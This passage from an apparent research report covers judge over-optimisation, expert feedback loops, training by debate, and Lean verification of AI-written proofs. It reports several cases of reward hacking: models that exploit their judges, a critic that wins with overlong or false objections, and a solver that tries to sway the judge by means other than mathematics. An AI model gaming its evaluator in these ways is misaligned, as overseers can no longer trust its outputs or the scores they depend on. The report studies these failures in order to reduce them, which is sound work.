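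A likely explanation is that the small judges had learned the reference judge's reasoning so well that they shared its weaknesses, so outputs that exploited one also exploited the other. Any experiment that treats a model's ratings as the truth, including that of Gao and colleagues, can't detect failures that the model misses. The one visible sign was that the ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which would be a good moment for someone to read the outputs.

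Developers can also change the criteria instead of the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one method that repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and another that randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Neither method would obviously help if the judge misapplies sound criteria.

### Fresh feedback from an expert

Judges go wrong partly because the model stops writing the kind of output they were trained on. Developers can therefore pause training, ask an expert to assess the new outputs, update the judge and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that dividing the same total drift d into k rounds would add γd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate depends on each updated judge being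 as good for its round as the first judge was at the start.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for proposed alignment research projects. A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories, Opus 4.5 for the plans) stood in for the human expert, writing detailed comments on an output and then scoring it out of 100.

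Because the expert was a model, Ye and Benton could afford to train directly on its scores for around 100,000 outputs. This raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and asked how much of them a cheap judge could recover with far fewer expert assessments. The cheap judge started as a copy of the model in training. In the version that changes only the judge's instructions, the loop works like this:

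1. The expert assesses some current outputs, and the researchers use its comments to produce several sets of grading instructions, for instance as a rubric.
2. They keep the sets that bring the cheap judge's scores closest to the expert's.
3. The model trains against the cheap judge for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average hasn't clearly dropped, training continues. If it has, the loop starts again with the latest outputs.

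The other version fine-tunes the cheap judge to write assessments like the expert's, and updates it with fresh ones every few hundred steps.

| Cheap judge | Stories: share of the gain recovered | Plans: share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

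Giving the judge new instructions helped with stories, but for plans it did no better than leaving the judge alone. Even with stories, almost all the benefit came from the first round, and the researchers found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Repeated feedback through new instructions alone therefore did much less than the formula of Gao and colleagues would suggest, while fine-tuning the judge worked far better.

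Written comments mattered more than scores. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run on stories, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. This may be partly because a comment identifies what made a story good, whereas a judge given only a score could credit any feature that good stories share. But the judge trained on scores also had to give a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring, which also made a difference for Liu and colleagues.

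The reduction from 100,000 assessments is large, but the remaining work would still be a lot for people. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each round, whereas the whole LMCA dataset contains 2,140 ratings. At ten minutes each, 3,000 assessments would take an expert 500 hours. Members of a human panel would also disagree with each other more than a single model disagrees with itself. The results for plans show that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus 4.5 rates highly, but they don't show that the planned experiments would work.

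### A critic that learns alongside the model

Debate gives the judge objections to consider instead of updating it with fresh feedback. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have only tested it on models that were already trained. In such tests, Carro and colleagues got mixed results with weaker AI judges. An early experiment that did train models to debate is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used questions about a story the judge could not see. As models became better at winning debates, their debates became slightly more useful to the judge. Training a lone consultant was less productive, partly because a judge is easier to exploit when nobody contradicts the consultant.

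The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training with best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver always chose the solution a weak judge rated highest. In programming, this raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. When the judge also read a critique, accuracy rose. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

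Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, writes a short critique before the judge decides. One model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times, Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

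In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. She increasingly tried to influence the judge by means other than mathematics, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob also took part, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and answer-key training.

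The two-point difference between the peaks matters less than what happened afterwards, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they calculated it as if several answers to the same problem were independent. Debate also needed more steps to reach its peak.

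In the first attempts, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will, by default, exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about a long philosophical argument.

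Rewards also mattered more than instructions. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he got no reward for agreeing with Alice. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob made false claims about Alice's solutions, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He improved only slowly, although another version of him had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a judge that won't accept the truth can limit even a critic that recognizes it.

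Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which a Qwen3 model trained through debate on the MATH problems. Its accuracy rose, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections. The model's accuracy can improve while the judge gets worse because training depends on the difference between rewards. Suppose a critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for right answers and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 78% to 54%, which makes it nearly useless for deciding which answers to rely on. But it still accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, so the solver still learns to give right answers.

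Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment got almost all of the benefit from a critic that hadn't been optimised, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. The difference may arise because best-of-N sampling only chooses among outputs the model already produces, while reinforcement learning can lead it to new ones that a fixed critic can't answer. That would be a reason to train the critic too.

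### Checking by hand when there is no answer key

On conceptual questions, developers would have no answer key for checking whether a remedy was working. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments on such questions may be much harder for a judge to recognise than mistakes in mathematics. Developers could still have experts read a sample of outputs during training, as in Ye and Benton's loop.

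Someone who reads 100 outputs has only a 10% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in one output in 1,000, but a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs in 3% of outputs. Exploited flaws tend to spread quickly during training. In almost all of the runs where the model exploited a planted bias, Wang and colleagues found that the share of outputs with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Reading outputs regularly should therefore catch many such flaws in time to stop training, though it wouldn't show that the finished model is free of rare ones.

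This assumes that the experts recognise the flaw when they see it. If they accepted 65% of flawed outputs, as people did after one kind of model training in the study by Wen and colleagues, a hundred readings would have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw only if it occurred in more than 8% of outputs. Experts might miss fewer flaws if they also saw a critic's objections to each output. None of these experiments combined the two remedies in this way.

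## What AI-written research shows about producing and checking at scale

Having experts check a model's outputs works only while there are enough experts to read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step, and people have to read the rest.

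OpenAI warned in its notes that results without such code might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three papers. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

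None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but that is weak evidence that the lack of it mattered. About 55% of the papers had none, so if withdrawals were random, all three would lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). And since the other two were withdrawn because of the error in the first, there was only one error, and the chance of it occurring in a paper without Lean code was 55%. OpenAI may also have formalised the easier papers first.

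### The effort of reading

On a Mastodon server for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who found most or all of the papers hard to read, even for experts. A colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of one and got it, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. In Cole's *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (2026), Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, also says that AI-written proofs are very hard to read, and he adds that there are too few experts to check them.

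In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention needed to do so. They have held this view of proof since 1979, but the release made their point about attention much more pressing.

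If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each of the roughly 400 papers that have no Lean code, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which comes to about 1,100 hours for all 372. The 20 hours is a guess, but checking would take longer than writing unless it averaged less than three hours a paper. Each paper may still be easier for a person to check than to write, but that doesn't help much when a machine does the writing and people do the checking.

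### What Lean settles

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Steps in the proof can use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Lean rejects any proof with a gap, which would include almost everything mathematicians have published in ordinary prose. But it almost never accepts a proof that doesn't establish the formal statement, so even if only one in a hundred of a model's attempts were sound, nearly all those Lean accepted would be. Certifying proofs requires this level of reliability, and no language model that judges proofs comes close to it.

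The rate of false acceptance isn't exactly zero, because the kernel is software. Lean has already had one *soundness bug*, a fault that could let a false proof through. A 2026 post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, treats further ones as possible.

Until recently, the main obstacle was writing formal proofs. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

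### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The theorem becomes false if someone writes it in Lean with a, b and c as natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so people would find this mistake.

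A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation, found that its most common problem was errors in matching formal statements to the original research. Sometimes the code assumed a claim it was supposed to prove.

OpenAI's release has a cruder version of the problem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with code would be wrong in about 13% of cases, even though Lean made no mistake.

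Researchers have begun to use AI for this kind of checking too. In *EconCSLib*, a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, so that a person can compare the translation with the paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes asking a model to look for subtle errors in the statements and the definitions they use. Vechev's group found mismatches in work by OpenAI, the company Axiom Math and others, and built a system called HumanLean to prevent them. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it formalised. Nine papers is a small sample, though, and a system that got 28% of papers wrong would still have a 5% chance of passing that test. And when a model does the comparing, a language model is again judging a text, and no kernel checks its judgement.

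Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They also prove that translating faithfully from ordinary language is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper.

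Leonardo de Moura, who developed Lean, considers mistakes in the statement serious but worries less about a mismatched argument if the result stands. This seems right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A mismatched argument is more of a problem for anyone learning from the text, including a model. If a developer trained a model on papers because Lean had verified their theorems, the written reasoning might never have been checked, and the papers could reach right conclusions through bad arguments, as the VAIR solutions do.

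Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. A proof checker could have approved all of them. Referees judge novelty and importance, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that some of Axiom's Lean-checked proofs have passed peer review. For those papers, human mathematicians wrote an explanation to go with the formal proof.

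### Errors in a proof that people had accepted

Axiom has also used Lean on a proof by human mathematicians. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the objects mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the proof into Lean in 24 days.

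The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification, where the formal proof had to take a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

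So the experts who accepted the classification were right about the conclusion but wrong about some of the steps. This is somewhat reassuring about long arguments. In the calculation for obfuscated arguments, any bad step makes the whole argument fail, but in mathematics people can often repair one, although OpenAI lost three papers to a sign error. The classification is also a favourable example, because mathematicians had been using it for decades and might well have come across a group that was missing from it.

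It also matters whether Axiom proved the right statement. The statement depends on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to the post on Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked. If one of them described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose, because adding extra groups to the list would only make the theorem easier to prove.

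Mathematicians can now do this on a smaller scale. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify one's own papers, with instructions for others. Checking more papers this way would give a much better idea of how often ordinary peer review misses errors than checking one famous theorem can.

### Counting errors that nobody has found

Lean had to check every step of the classification, so a gap in the argument couldn't go unnoticed. Nobody knows how many errors remain in OpenAI's papers without Lean code. Three withdrawals out of about 400 papers is less than 1%, but we can't judge the error rate from that without knowing how many of the papers people have read carefully. If they had read 40, three bad papers would be 7.5% of those read.

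*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August. It warns that a collection of favourable reports can mislead readers into thinking the matter is settled. Readers also need to know which arguments the auditors reconstructed and which results they accepted from the literature without checking.

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals, and the same method could estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same papers. One finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 20 in total, and both reviewers missed about 6 of them. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend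 to miss the same errors, which is likely if both are language models.

Nobody has put 722 recent papers by people through the same scrutiny, so even with a good estimate, the withdrawals can't show whether the model makes mistakes more often than human mathematicians do. OpenAI also decided what to release, so the papers don't show how often the model fails or how well it can tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

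### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings of its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. For that report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, finding security holes or making code faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public evidence.

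METR published newer results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

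So on tasks without a checker, models had trouble with both producing and judging. That weakens the hope that a model will be good at judging whatever it is bad at producing. It doesn't show which ability is further ahead, because designing an evaluation and scoring a philosophical argument are different tasks with different standards.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Here too, the gap may exist because one job is much easier than the other, not because the agents are better at checking. A fair comparison would have the agents write the inference code and also judge other attempts at the same code.

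The weakness that METR found has two plausible explanations, and METR's results fit both. Judgement may be intrinsically harder for these models, or they may have had less useful training in it, since developers can more easily reward success on tasks that are easy to verify. The judge that learned from a few hundred expert ratings of arguments improved quickly, which suggests that training is at least part of the explanation. Designing evaluations would probably be harder to teach this way, because an expert may have to build and run an evaluation before knowing whether it is any good.
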